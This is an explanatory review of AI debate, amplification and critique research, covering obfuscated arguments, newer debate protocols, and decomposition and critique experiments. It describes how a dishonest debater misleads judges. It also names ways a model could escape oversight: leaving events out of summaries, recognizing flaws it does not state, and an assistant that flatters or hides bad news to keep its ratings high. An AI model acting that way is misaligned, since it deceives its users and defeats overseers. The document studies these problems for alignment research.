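Debate's alignment claim depends on Irving and colleagues' premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, rather than on a chain of aligned models. One reason to believe this premise is that a false answer needs false support somewhere, and the opponent only has to find one weak point. The premise may fail, though, because debates have a length limit and a misleading claim that takes ten seconds to make can take ten minutes to correct.

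*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple mathematical model of debate. The world consists of many features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on each revealed feature, but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

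The debaters in this model never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The central premise therefore holds by assumption for simple facts. A false answer can still win, because the debaters choose which facts to reveal.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate gives the true answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. One more relevant feature can make the result as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question where this happens.

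Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose the question is whether all 50 bolts in a bridge are sound, and they are. The honest debater has to show the judge every bolt, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. Other debates are unstable, meaning the outcome stays open until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until the last switch is revealed. A dishonest debater can also distract the judge by pointing to an apparent problem, and the honest one then has to use a turn to reveal the fact that explains it away. With enough of these distractions, the judge runs out of patience before the debate reaches the main question.

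Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as with the pros and cons of buying a car. Each debater's best strategy is then to present its strongest evidence, and the judge's error depends only on the evidence left out. Suppose there are four pros, which multiply the odds in favor of buying by 8, 4, 4 and 4, and two cons, which divide them by 16 and 2. The judge starts at even odds. If each side presents its two best arguments, the pros multiply the odds by 32 and the cons divide them by 32, so the judge ends up undecided. All the evidence gives odds of 16 to 1 in favor. With two more rounds, the judge would have heard the other two pros and reached the right answer.

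Kovařík and Carey also suggest a way to detect failures. If it matters a lot who speaks first, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

Their model leaves out high-level claims, which they consider critical for debate to succeed. Such claims make the bridge question easy, because the honest debater can say that all 50 bolts are sound and challenge the opponent to name a bad one. But the rule also has to work when the debater making the claim is lying, in which case the honest opponent has to find the bad bolt.

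### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes an honest debater knows that an argument has a flaw but can't find it. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can often cause this with an obfuscated argument. This is a false argument made of many steps, whose flaw neither debater can find with feasible effort.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater maintains that the number is prime, picks some value X, and separately claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and that no prime factor is larger than X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, which neither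 debater can feasibly do.

The honest debater can only guess which claim to attack, and the dishonest debater can then split that claim's range again. Ten splits give 1,024 ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor. If the honest debater guesses at random each time, the debate has at most a 1 in 512 chance of ending on a false claim. Otherwise the judge sees a true claim and sides with the dishonest debater. Bob won the prime-counting debate because he could work out which half's count was false, but here neither debater can work out which half contains a factor.

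The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that some step must be wrong although nobody can say which. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who insists it contains a hidden flaw. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little.

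The researchers couldn't find a similar giveaway in the false arguments that people built for the physics questions. To build such an argument, a debater chooses a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the debater's answer is right but has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has many false assumptions to draw on, without knowing which ones they are. Honest arguments about the same problems were also long and fragile. One had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the honest side.

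If the judge accepts long arguments whenever nobody finds a flaw, false ones get through, which weakens debate's alignment claim. Rejecting them all would mean losing true answers as well, which weakens the competitiveness claim. The judge could then accept only conclusions with short arguments, or with arguments robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified in this way, and that iterated amplification may face the same limit.

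The debaters can't simply write out all their reasoning for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that reasoning can be short in a form an AI system can judge, yet far too long for the system to produce in a form people can judge.

### Protocols that resist obfuscation

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges a small piece directly. Alice earns points for correctly identifying the direction of Bob's errors.

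Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime, and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob runs the fast test and knows that she is wrong, but not which range contains the factor. He gives each claim "no factor in this range" a probability of 90%. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. She is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 points each time, but loses 0.9 points the one time she picks the range with the factor. On average she gains nothing, so Bob wins by being honest about his uncertainty.

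The proof establishes soundness, meaning that a dishonest Alice can't profit, and completeness, meaning that an honest Alice can win. Soundness matters for alignment, and completeness matters for competitiveness. For completeness, Alice must know the answers to all her subclaims, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. Soundness doesn't depend on stability. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

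The soundness guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with some false answers. Bob also has to fit his strategy to Alice's, and the bound on his extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, and this time she answers every one. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

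For example, Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical method, and marks 66 of them as supporting it. If her overall claim is false, she must have marked at least 17 of the 66 wrongly, so checking one of them at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If she marks only 50, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and a random check might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Bob can reject that argument as too sensitive to a single error.

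If a debate has at least a one in four chance of staying on a false claim at each of five levels, it has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching Alice. About 3,100 debates are then enough to catch her 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims under each claim, checking the whole tree would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

Unlike the earlier protocol, this one gives a guarantee for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. The stability requirement remains a serious restriction. If a proof has 1,024 steps and every one must be right, the number of debates needed is at least on the order of the number of steps, so debate saves little or nothing over checking the whole proof.

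Both protocols assume the human verdict on the final small claim is correct. They also address only outer alignment, because they make answering honestly the winning strategy but don't determine what a trained debater is trying to achieve. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) found that debaters can serve other aims even when they argue honestly and the verdicts are correct.

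### Four possible outcomes

The table gives an example of each combination of success and failure on the two claims, using an AI personal assistant.

| | Aligned | Not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive** | An assistant that plans better than any person and tries to do what its user wants. Both schemes aim for this. | An equally capable assistant, trained to maximize user satisfaction, that hides bad news to keep its ratings high. |
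| **Not competitive** | An assistant that has learned a careful person's methods and good intentions, but can do no more than that person. | An assistant that flatters its user to get good ratings and also books the wrong flights. |

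## What the decomposition experiments measured

Decomposition experiments test how well a group of people, or several calls to a model, can answer a question by splitting it into parts. Most of them score the answers against known correct ones, so they mainly test the competitiveness claim. One way to check whether a result also bears on the alignment claim is to ask whether the score would change if the experiment were repeated with a model that tries to mislead its overseer.

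### Puzzles with a hand-written decomposer

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues used iterated amplification to train a network from scratch on five kinds of puzzle, with a hand-written program in place of the person H. One puzzle is about repeating a fixed shuffle of 64 items. Imagine 64 people, each of whom always passes a parcel to the same recipient. Ann has the parcel, and the question is who will have it after 13 passes. The program splits this into three subquestions:

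1. Who has the parcel after six passes?
2. Who has it after six more passes, starting from that person?
3. To whom does that second person pass it?

The network answers the first two, and the program looks up the third. The network is then trained to name the final holder directly. The puzzles started with 8 items and grew toward 64, getting harder whenever the network reached 85% accuracy.

| Puzzle | What the question asks | Calls to the decomposer |
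|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to each other | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of a shuffle | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by all points connected to a given point | 20,000 |
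| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links | 24,000 |

Amplification performed almost as well as the baseline of direct training on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. This is evidence for the competitiveness claim, in both performance and computation, but only for puzzles that a short program can split into simpler questions. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples of decomposition.

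This is the only experiment described here with both distillation and a fully repeated loop. The network learned from answers that it had helped to produce, so an early mistake could have spread through later rounds. The final accuracy shows that mistakes didn't accumulate badly, but it doesn't provide similar evidence about the network's motives. A network that has seen only shuffles and graphs has had little opportunity to develop aims of its own, and one with such aims would have got the same score by solving the puzzles.

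### People with ten minutes each

The non-profit Ought studied decomposition with people in every role, because language models at the time couldn't do open-ended reasoning. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), Goldhaber and Evans describe an early trial that Ought's team advised on. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes to read the notes and code earlier players had left and add something useful.

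The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem. On one problem, 41 players worked in succession without fixing an error that was in a single line of code, because the problem was too large for them to find the error in ten minutes.

Without a rigorous comparison, Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than people working alone. Any inefficiency could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The relay was also a loose test of decomposition, since players inherited the whole problem instead of a self-contained part. One player recalled making the most progress when there was a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem,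 such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, said its early trials were meant to get good feedback on the setup, which changed a lot from week to week, and that running them at a larger scale would have been a mistake. Ought didn't intend them to settle whether decomposition works. It also seems to have preferred ambitious tasks, where success would have made a strong case for decomposition but failure would have proved little. The poor results are therefore weak evidence against the competitiveness claim.

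All the players in the relay were trying to solve the problem, so the trial didn't test the alignment claim. Stuhlmüller makes the same distinction for factored cognition in general, describing it as relevant to alignment but not an approach to alignment on its own. Even if people can split up complex thinking, someone still has to explain how to use this to train aligned systems.

### Judges who see only one part

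In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce that ability with a tree of small tasks. The trees for interesting tasks had also become extremely large. Finally, a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs a way to rank imperfect copies, and evaluation provides one.

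In the new trials, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review and gave different answers, one honest and one meant to trick the judge. The judge could ask both experts up to six questions. For each question, a new judge decided which reply was honest, asking further questions if necessary. The experts could argue as they liked but couldn't misquote the review.

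These trials bear on the alignment claim because their design included an expert who wanted to mislead the judges. They measured whether judges could resist such an expert, who knew more than they did, but not whether training would produce one.

Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. Players' tactics tended to fit this game's rules and were unlikely to work elsewhere. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and still had no answer to the original question. Ought then let the experts agree to pursue a single branch, which made the game more like debate. It also planned to give each small task to several people, so that a malicious expert couldn't win because of one careless judge.

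A simpler trial followed in January 2020. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) replaced the live exchange with prepared arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with quotes and smaller claims. A second expert chose quotes to rebut each step. Judges who hadn't read the review saw one step each, and the method accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

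| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method rejected nearly all the false claims, but also more than half of the true ones. The judges disagreed widely, and Ought decided how to combine their estimates after seeing the data, choosing for each row the best settings that kept false acceptances rare. With other settings, accuracy on the largest trees fell as low as 55%. The difference between the last two rows is also too small to show that adding subclaims helped.

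The mistakes show how a false argument can survive being checked piece by piece. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes were genuine and described the activists as "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review made clear that they were older, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but the rebutting expert couldn't fit this evidence into a 200-character quote. In other cases the supporting evidence had a gap, and a quote can't show what is missing.

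This trial is also some evidence about alignment, because the people who wrote arguments for false claims tried to make them convincing. More skillful deception would probably have produced worse scores. But the writers worked for Ought and knew the purpose of the trial, and their arguments had only a few steps. A capable model under pressure to win might find much better ways to mislead the judges.

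### Summaries of whole books

GPT-3 made it possible to replace many of the people in these experiments with a model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, the most ambitious decomposition experiment of the period, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarize novels, a task that takes people many hours. The model could read only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, while the books in the training data averaged more than 100,000 words.

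A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of these summaries, and continued until it had a single summary of the whole book. For training, people either wrote a summary or chose the better of two by the model. They worked from the same text as the model, which above the bottom level was the model's own earlier summaries. They could therefore supervise a summary of a book they had never read. Without the model's help, each training example for a whole-book summary would have cost more than 50 times as much.

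Wu and colleagues tested their models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 hadn't seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

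The main baseline was a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate human-written summaries. For the largest model, the full method, which added reinforcement learning from people's choices between summaries, clearly beat this baseline. Both versions split the books in the same way, so the comparison shows the benefit of training on people's choices but doesn't isolate the benefit of decomposition.

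Wu and colleagues also used BookSum, an existing collection of book summaries, to compare their models with systems trained by other methods. This comes closer to testing whether decomposition is competitive with those methods. Their best model scored 43.2 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, against 39.5 for a fine-tuned T5 model, but it had 175 billion parameters and T5 had 11 billion. Their 6-billion-parameter model scored 36.8, below T5, although it did better than T5 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

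The experiment included part of the amplification loop. Models trained on lower levels produced the input for training on higher ones, and the researchers repeated this with newer models. They didn't distill the tree into a single model that goes straight from a book to its summary. Such a model would have needed to take in far more text at once, and it wouldn't have saved much computation, because most of the computation went into reading the passages at the bottom of the tree.

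Training on more of the tree didn't clearly help. Models trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of a book and the step that combined them did about as well as models trained on every level. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Small errors accumulated at each level, and whole-book summaries were rated lower than summaries from any of the individual tasks. These results cast some doubt on the claim that repeating the scheme can keep raising performance.

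Some errors came from the decomposition. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A fixed split can also lose a theme built from many small details, such as growing resentment between two characters, if no single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary.

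Wu and colleagues presented the work as a contribution to alignment because it trains a model on people's judgments of the actual goal instead of a convenient substitute. This supports outer alignment, at least for summaries, but the evidence about the model's intent is weaker. A model could have hidden an event by leaving it out of a bottom-level summary, and people judging the levels above would have had no way to notice. The final raters had read the books, so crude distortions would have lowered the scores, but they couldn't have told a subtle distortion from an innocent mistake like the marriage proposal. The tree makes some checks easier, since a reader can trace a suspicious statement back to its source passage.

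### Steps that GPT-3 could take

Other experimenters changed only the prompt, not GPT-3 itself. *Factored Cognition*, by the open research group EleutherAI, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, which it did badly, using expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The model either answered at once or simplified the expression one step at a time. In a third version, the researchers added blank spaces before the answer so that the model processed as much text as in the step-by-step version.

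| Levels of nesting | Answer at once | Answer after blank spaces | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40% | 13.90% | 66.35% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 2.75% | 39.45% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 1.45% | 17.20% |

The blank spaces control for the extra computation. They made results slightly worse, so the improvement must have come from the written steps. As the problems got harder, the advantage shrank from 51 percentage points to about 16. At three levels, GPT-3 got the format wrong in almost half of its attempts, often by leaving brackets unbalanced.

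EleutherAI also tested a branching tree, in which GPT-3 decided what to compute first and then combined the results. At one level, accuracy was 22.0% with decomposition and 2.8% without it. At three levels, it was 0.9% with decomposition and zero without it. On word problems with five possible answers, where guessing gives 20%, GPT-3 scored 20.8% from examples without worked steps and 22.5% from examples with them. The researchers suspected that the data were too messy and that the worked steps still skipped difficult parts of the reasoning.

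*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), a larger study at Google, compared least-to-most prompting with a stronger baseline, chain-of-thought prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt show the model how to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In least-to-most prompting, the model first breaks the problem into a list of easier ones, then solves them in order, and each new prompt includes the answers so far. A long problem becomes a series of small tasks that resemble the short examples in the prompt.

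Zhou and colleagues' tests included three established benchmarks. In SCAN, a model must turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems. DROP consists of questions about passages, and they used only the numerical ones. In another test, the model had to join the last letter of each word in a list, so that "think, machine" becomes "ke". All the scores below come from code-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 family.

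| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters of 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Last letters of 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| SCAN, long commands | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| DROP, football | 59.56% | 73.42% |
| DROP, other subjects | 74.77% | 82.45% |
| GSM8K, two-step problems | 76.68% | 74.53% |
| GSM8K, five steps or more | 39.07% | 45.23% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.87% | 62.39% |

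The least-to-most prompt for last letters contained more text, so Zhou and colleagues also gave the chain-of-thought baseline more examples. With eight examples, the baseline reached 38.4% on lists of 12 words, still far below the 74% for least-to-most prompting. Errors still built up under least-to-most prompting. Joining 12 letters one at a time takes 11 steps, so 74% overall accuracy corresponds to about 97% per step if errors are independent. Most of the mistakes were dropped or repeated letters.

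SCAN also allows a rare comparison with systems trained for the task. Some of these had already reached 100% accuracy, but they needed special components and more than 15,000 training examples. Least-to-most prompting came within a fraction of a percentage point of that score with 8 examples of how to split a command and 14 of how to translate one. This is a good result for efficiency, at least if one ignores the expense of training GPT-3.

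Decomposition helped most where it was obvious how to split the problem. It made little difference on GSM8K overall, although Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every problem it had failed if a person supplied the right decomposition. The model often couldn't work out which steps to take, even though it could carry them out. Prompts for one subject also transferred badly to others. Examples of how to split a mathematics problem didn't teach the model to split a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

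The competitiveness claim assumes that someone can find a useful way to split hard questions. When a person supplies the decomposition, that person may be doing the hardest part of the work. A good score then shows what the person and the model can do together, but it is weaker evidence of how the scheme would work on questions too hard for the person to split.

None of these prompted experiments included distillation or a repeated loop, and none had an overseer who could be misled, because a program checked the answers against a key. A model with bad intent could have earned the same scores by answering correctly.

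### Science questions and visible steps

Ought returned to decomposition with language models in Elicit, its AI research assistant. To answer a science question from published papers, Elicit would suggest subquestions, find relevant papers, answer each subquestion from a paper's abstract, and combine the answers. Stuhlmüller described this as a natural continuation of Ought's trials with people. The aim was to match or outperform end-to-end training, in which a model learns to answer the question directly.

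Ought developed such programs through what it called iterated decomposition, in which a person examines where a program goes wrong and improves that part. One program was meant to determine whether a medical study used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. Ought's tools recorded the input and output of every step so that developers could find the one that had failed. "Iterated" here refers to people revising a program, not to the training loop of iterated amplification, and the procedure has no distillation step.

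As with least-to-most prompting, better answers from a revised program are evidence about performance. They also depend on how much effort people put into revising the program, which makes a fair baseline harder to define. A single call with a simple prompt is a weak baseline for a program that someone has corrected many times.

The case for safety depends on the visible steps. Stuhlmüller wanted the written reasoning to be readable, complete, and responsible for the conclusion. Giving each step only part of the context helps with the last two, because a call to the model can't rely on reasoning that happened somewhere else. If all three conditions hold, any attempt to mislead the user has to appear in some step, where a person could find it. A high score doesn't show that the conditions hold. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that even after fine-tuning, Elicit misrepresented its sources about 10%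 of the time, which he called unacceptable.

### Models that split questions themselves

In 2022, Press and colleagues described a weakness of GPT-3 that helps to explain why decomposition worked so well. The model often answered two questions correctly but failed to combine the answers. For example, it might correctly say who wrote a book and when that person was born, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. They called this the compositionality gap. Their remedy, self-ask prompting, has the model write and answer follow-up questions before it answers the original one. This creates a small decomposition tree inside a single piece of text, again without any training.

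Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models by counting how often a model failed a combined question when it could do each step separately. On four kinds of task with 100 examples each, the gap fell from 72% to 39% as the Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the drop came at the smaller sizes, and there was none between 70 billion and 405 billion.

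The gap was smaller for models trained to reason at length, especially in OpenAI's case. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered directly, and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. For models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it was 41% for V3, which answered directly, and 31% for the reasoning model R1. Each reasoning model could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about o4-mini to establish why it did better. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

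These reasoning models had learned to work through intermediate steps without being given a list of subquestions. This gave them at least part of the advantage that experimenters had obtained from GPT-3 with carefully written prompts. The old comparisons are therefore a poor guide to what explicit decomposition would add today. A new experiment would need to compare explicit decomposition with a reasoning model allowed about the same amount of computation.

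Ought's researchers had expected training on final results to eventually overtake multi-step programs unless developers had much better tools for building them. They thought these programs were ahead only because language models were still weak. Stuhlmüller had argued that decomposition might be a safer way to train powerful AI if it could scale as well as end-to-end training. Reasoning models make that condition harder to meet, but they don't remove the possible safety advantage.

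Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for intermediate steps inside a small Llama model that answered directly. When the model had to translate the opposite of a word into Spanish, they could usually detect the English opposite in its internal activity before the Spanish word appeared. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, even when the year was right. Across tasks, detectable intermediate steps were only weakly related to accuracy.

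An overseer can't tell from a single model's correct answer whether the model followed the steps a person would have chosen. This is also true after distillation, because the trained model can reach the answers by different steps. To inspect the steps, the overseer has to keep running the decomposition tree and making all of its model calls.

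## What the critique and debate experiments measured

In most of the decomposition experiments, nobody tried to deceive the overseer. But critique and debate experiments usually include a false answer that someone disguises or defends, so their results depend partly on how well the judge resists being misled. The relevance of these results to the alignment claim therefore depends on who supplied the false answer and how hard they tried to make it convincing.

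### Debates about a hidden digit

The first debate experiment used no language at all. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The game went as follows:

1. Both debaters see an image of a digit. The judge doesn't.
2. Each debater claims that the image shows a particular digit. One claim is true and the other is false.
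3. The debaters take turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke at a time, until the judge has seen four pixels in one version of the game or six in another.
4. The judge compares the two claims in light of these pixels and picks the winner.

The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had already trained to guess digits from a few random pixels. They didn't train it further during the debates, because that would have required the correct answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

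Each debater was a search program rather than a trained model. Before choosing each pixel, it tried 10,000 continuations of the game and used the judge's network to check how they would turn out. The liar could therefore find real pixels that would mislead the judge. For example, much of the pen stroke in a 4 would also fit a 9.

The table gives the share of images for which the right digit won.

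| How the judge got its pixels | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar can change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar must keep to one claim | 85.2% | 88.9% |

When the liar had to keep to one claim, Irving and colleagues tried all nine false digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. When the liar could change its claim, it won whenever the judge's best guess out of all ten digits was wrong, so it could aim for whichever mistake became easiest during the game. This made lying much easier. They say the difference illustrates why short debates can be powerful, because a debater who has committed to a claim can't switch when that claim becomes hard to defend, which leaves the opponent with fewer arguments to answer.

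Commitment also made the result depend less on who moved first. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time if the liar started and 67.4% if the honest debater did. With commitment, the two figures were 90.4% and 87.4%. Kovařík and Carey proposed treating a strong effect of speaking order as a warning sign, and the game without commitment shows such an effect.

Random pixels are a weak baseline for debate, because an honest helper choosing the pixels alone would presumably beat them too. Debate adds an opponent because the judge can't know whether a lone helper is honest. Many later studies therefore compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, but the MNIST experiment did not include this comparison.

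The MNIST debate experiment also provides almost no evidence for the competitiveness claim. The honest debater started with the correct digit, and an ordinary network that sees the whole image classifies nearly every MNIST digit correctly without a debate.

The experiment bears more directly on the alignment claim. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and the liar in this experiment searched systematically for the best way to fool this particular judge. Irving and colleagues reasoned that if an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and debaters trained to play as well as possible would become honest. In much of the later work, hired writers or prompted models defended the false answers, and they may have been far less misleading than a debater that could test thousands of lies on the judge in advance.

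The liar still won on about 11% of the images when the debaters revealed six pixels. On those images, a debater trained to win would learn to lie. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink. An honest debater therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink. A consistent weakness like this is more dangerous in training than random errors by the judge, because a model can learn which lie works.

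Two features of the game limit how far the result extends to people arguing in words. First, the judge was a machine that had no prior opinions about the image and couldn't be swayed by confident or flattering language. Second, the debaters couldn't misreport a pixel, so they could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. A debater using language can also invent facts, misquote a source or make claims the judge can't check.

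Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, described it to a judge who couldn't see it, and could each reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully points out the cat's green eye, and Bob says the green is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would continue above and below that spot, and the argument narrows until they disagree about a single pixel that she can reveal. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally and reported no scores.

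### Critiques of summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques written in plain English by a language model helped people find flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage. In one example, a model described the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The critique corrected this to the video game Minecraft.

The same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, so any information it had about a summary's flaws should have been available to it when it wrote the critique. It learned to write critiques by imitating ones that people had written.

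Saunders and colleagues asked paid labelers to find as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from three sources: the model, a person trying to write a good summary, and the same person trying to write one with a serious flaw that would be hard to find.

Labelers with help wrote about 50% more critiques. Labelers working alone found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found flaws in 78% and lowered the average rating to 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but labelers also found more of the serious ones.

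A higher count of reported flaws doesn't by itself show better oversight, because someone who sees eight plausible complaints may accept some that are wrong. The deliberately misleading summaries provide a check on this, because their writers knew which flaw they had planted.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the summary's author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
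| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so labelers with help weren't simply accepting more invalid ones. This part of the study is also the most relevant to the alignment claim, because it included people trying to deceive the labelers, and better deception would have lowered the scores. Even with eight critiques to choose from, most labelers missed the planted flaw.

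But the deception came only from people. The model always helped the labelers, and nothing in its training rewarded it for hiding a flaw. Saunders and colleagues intended models to critique their own work, where a model could hide a flaw by leaving it out of its critiques. The experiment shows that a cooperative critic helps people catch human deception, but it wasn't designed to show whether a critic would stay cooperative if its own summary were misleading.

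Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model revised its summaries better with critiques than without them, which bears on the competitiveness claim. Critiques seemed to help, but only when the model wrote several and kept the one it rated most helpful, which takes extra computation. With roughly equal computation, writing several new summaries and keeping the best did about as well, and writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best may have done better.

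The task also left little room for improvement. People could check one of these summaries in about ten minutes, while critique is meant for work they can't check alone. The gain in flaws found is in one way more impressive because critiques helped even on an easy task, but Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks.

### Recognizing a flaw and stating it

A model may be able to tell that a summary is bad without being able to say what is wrong with it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities by their effect on the quality of the final summary:

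- Generating: the model writes one summary.
- Recognizing: the model writes two summaries, estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keeps the one that seems better.
- Stating: the model writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person checks whether the critiques are valid and how serious they are, then keeps the summary with the less serious problem.

Suppose one of two summaries gets the end of a story wrong. The model gives that summary an 80% chance of containing a flaw and the other a 30% chance, so choosing by the model's estimates gives the right summary. But if the model's critique of the bad summary mentions only a missing name, a person reading the critique may see no serious problem and choose the wrong summary.

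On the summaries, recognizing did better than generating, as expected. Recognizing also did better than stating. Larger models wrote better critiques, but they also became better at recognizing flaws, so this gap was about as wide for them as for small models.

Results on artificial tasks with known answers were mixed. Models did better at recognizing errors than stating them on a type of logic puzzle, but the reverse was true for adding six-digit numbers and for reading-comprehension questions. Stating can come out ahead because a person or program checks every critique, while recognizing depends on the model's own unchecked estimate. A model can therefore suggest an error it rates as uncertain and leave the decision to the checker.

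The gap matters for the alignment claim because an overseer who relies on critiques doesn't learn about the flaws that the model leaves out. If training rewards answers in which people can't find flaws even with the model's help, it will also reward answers whose flaws the model recognizes but doesn't state, and answers would come to look better than they are. If a model could explain to people why every poor answer is poor, they could easily spot misleading answers. Saunders and colleagues suggest that this might be a substantial step toward solving the technical side of alignment.

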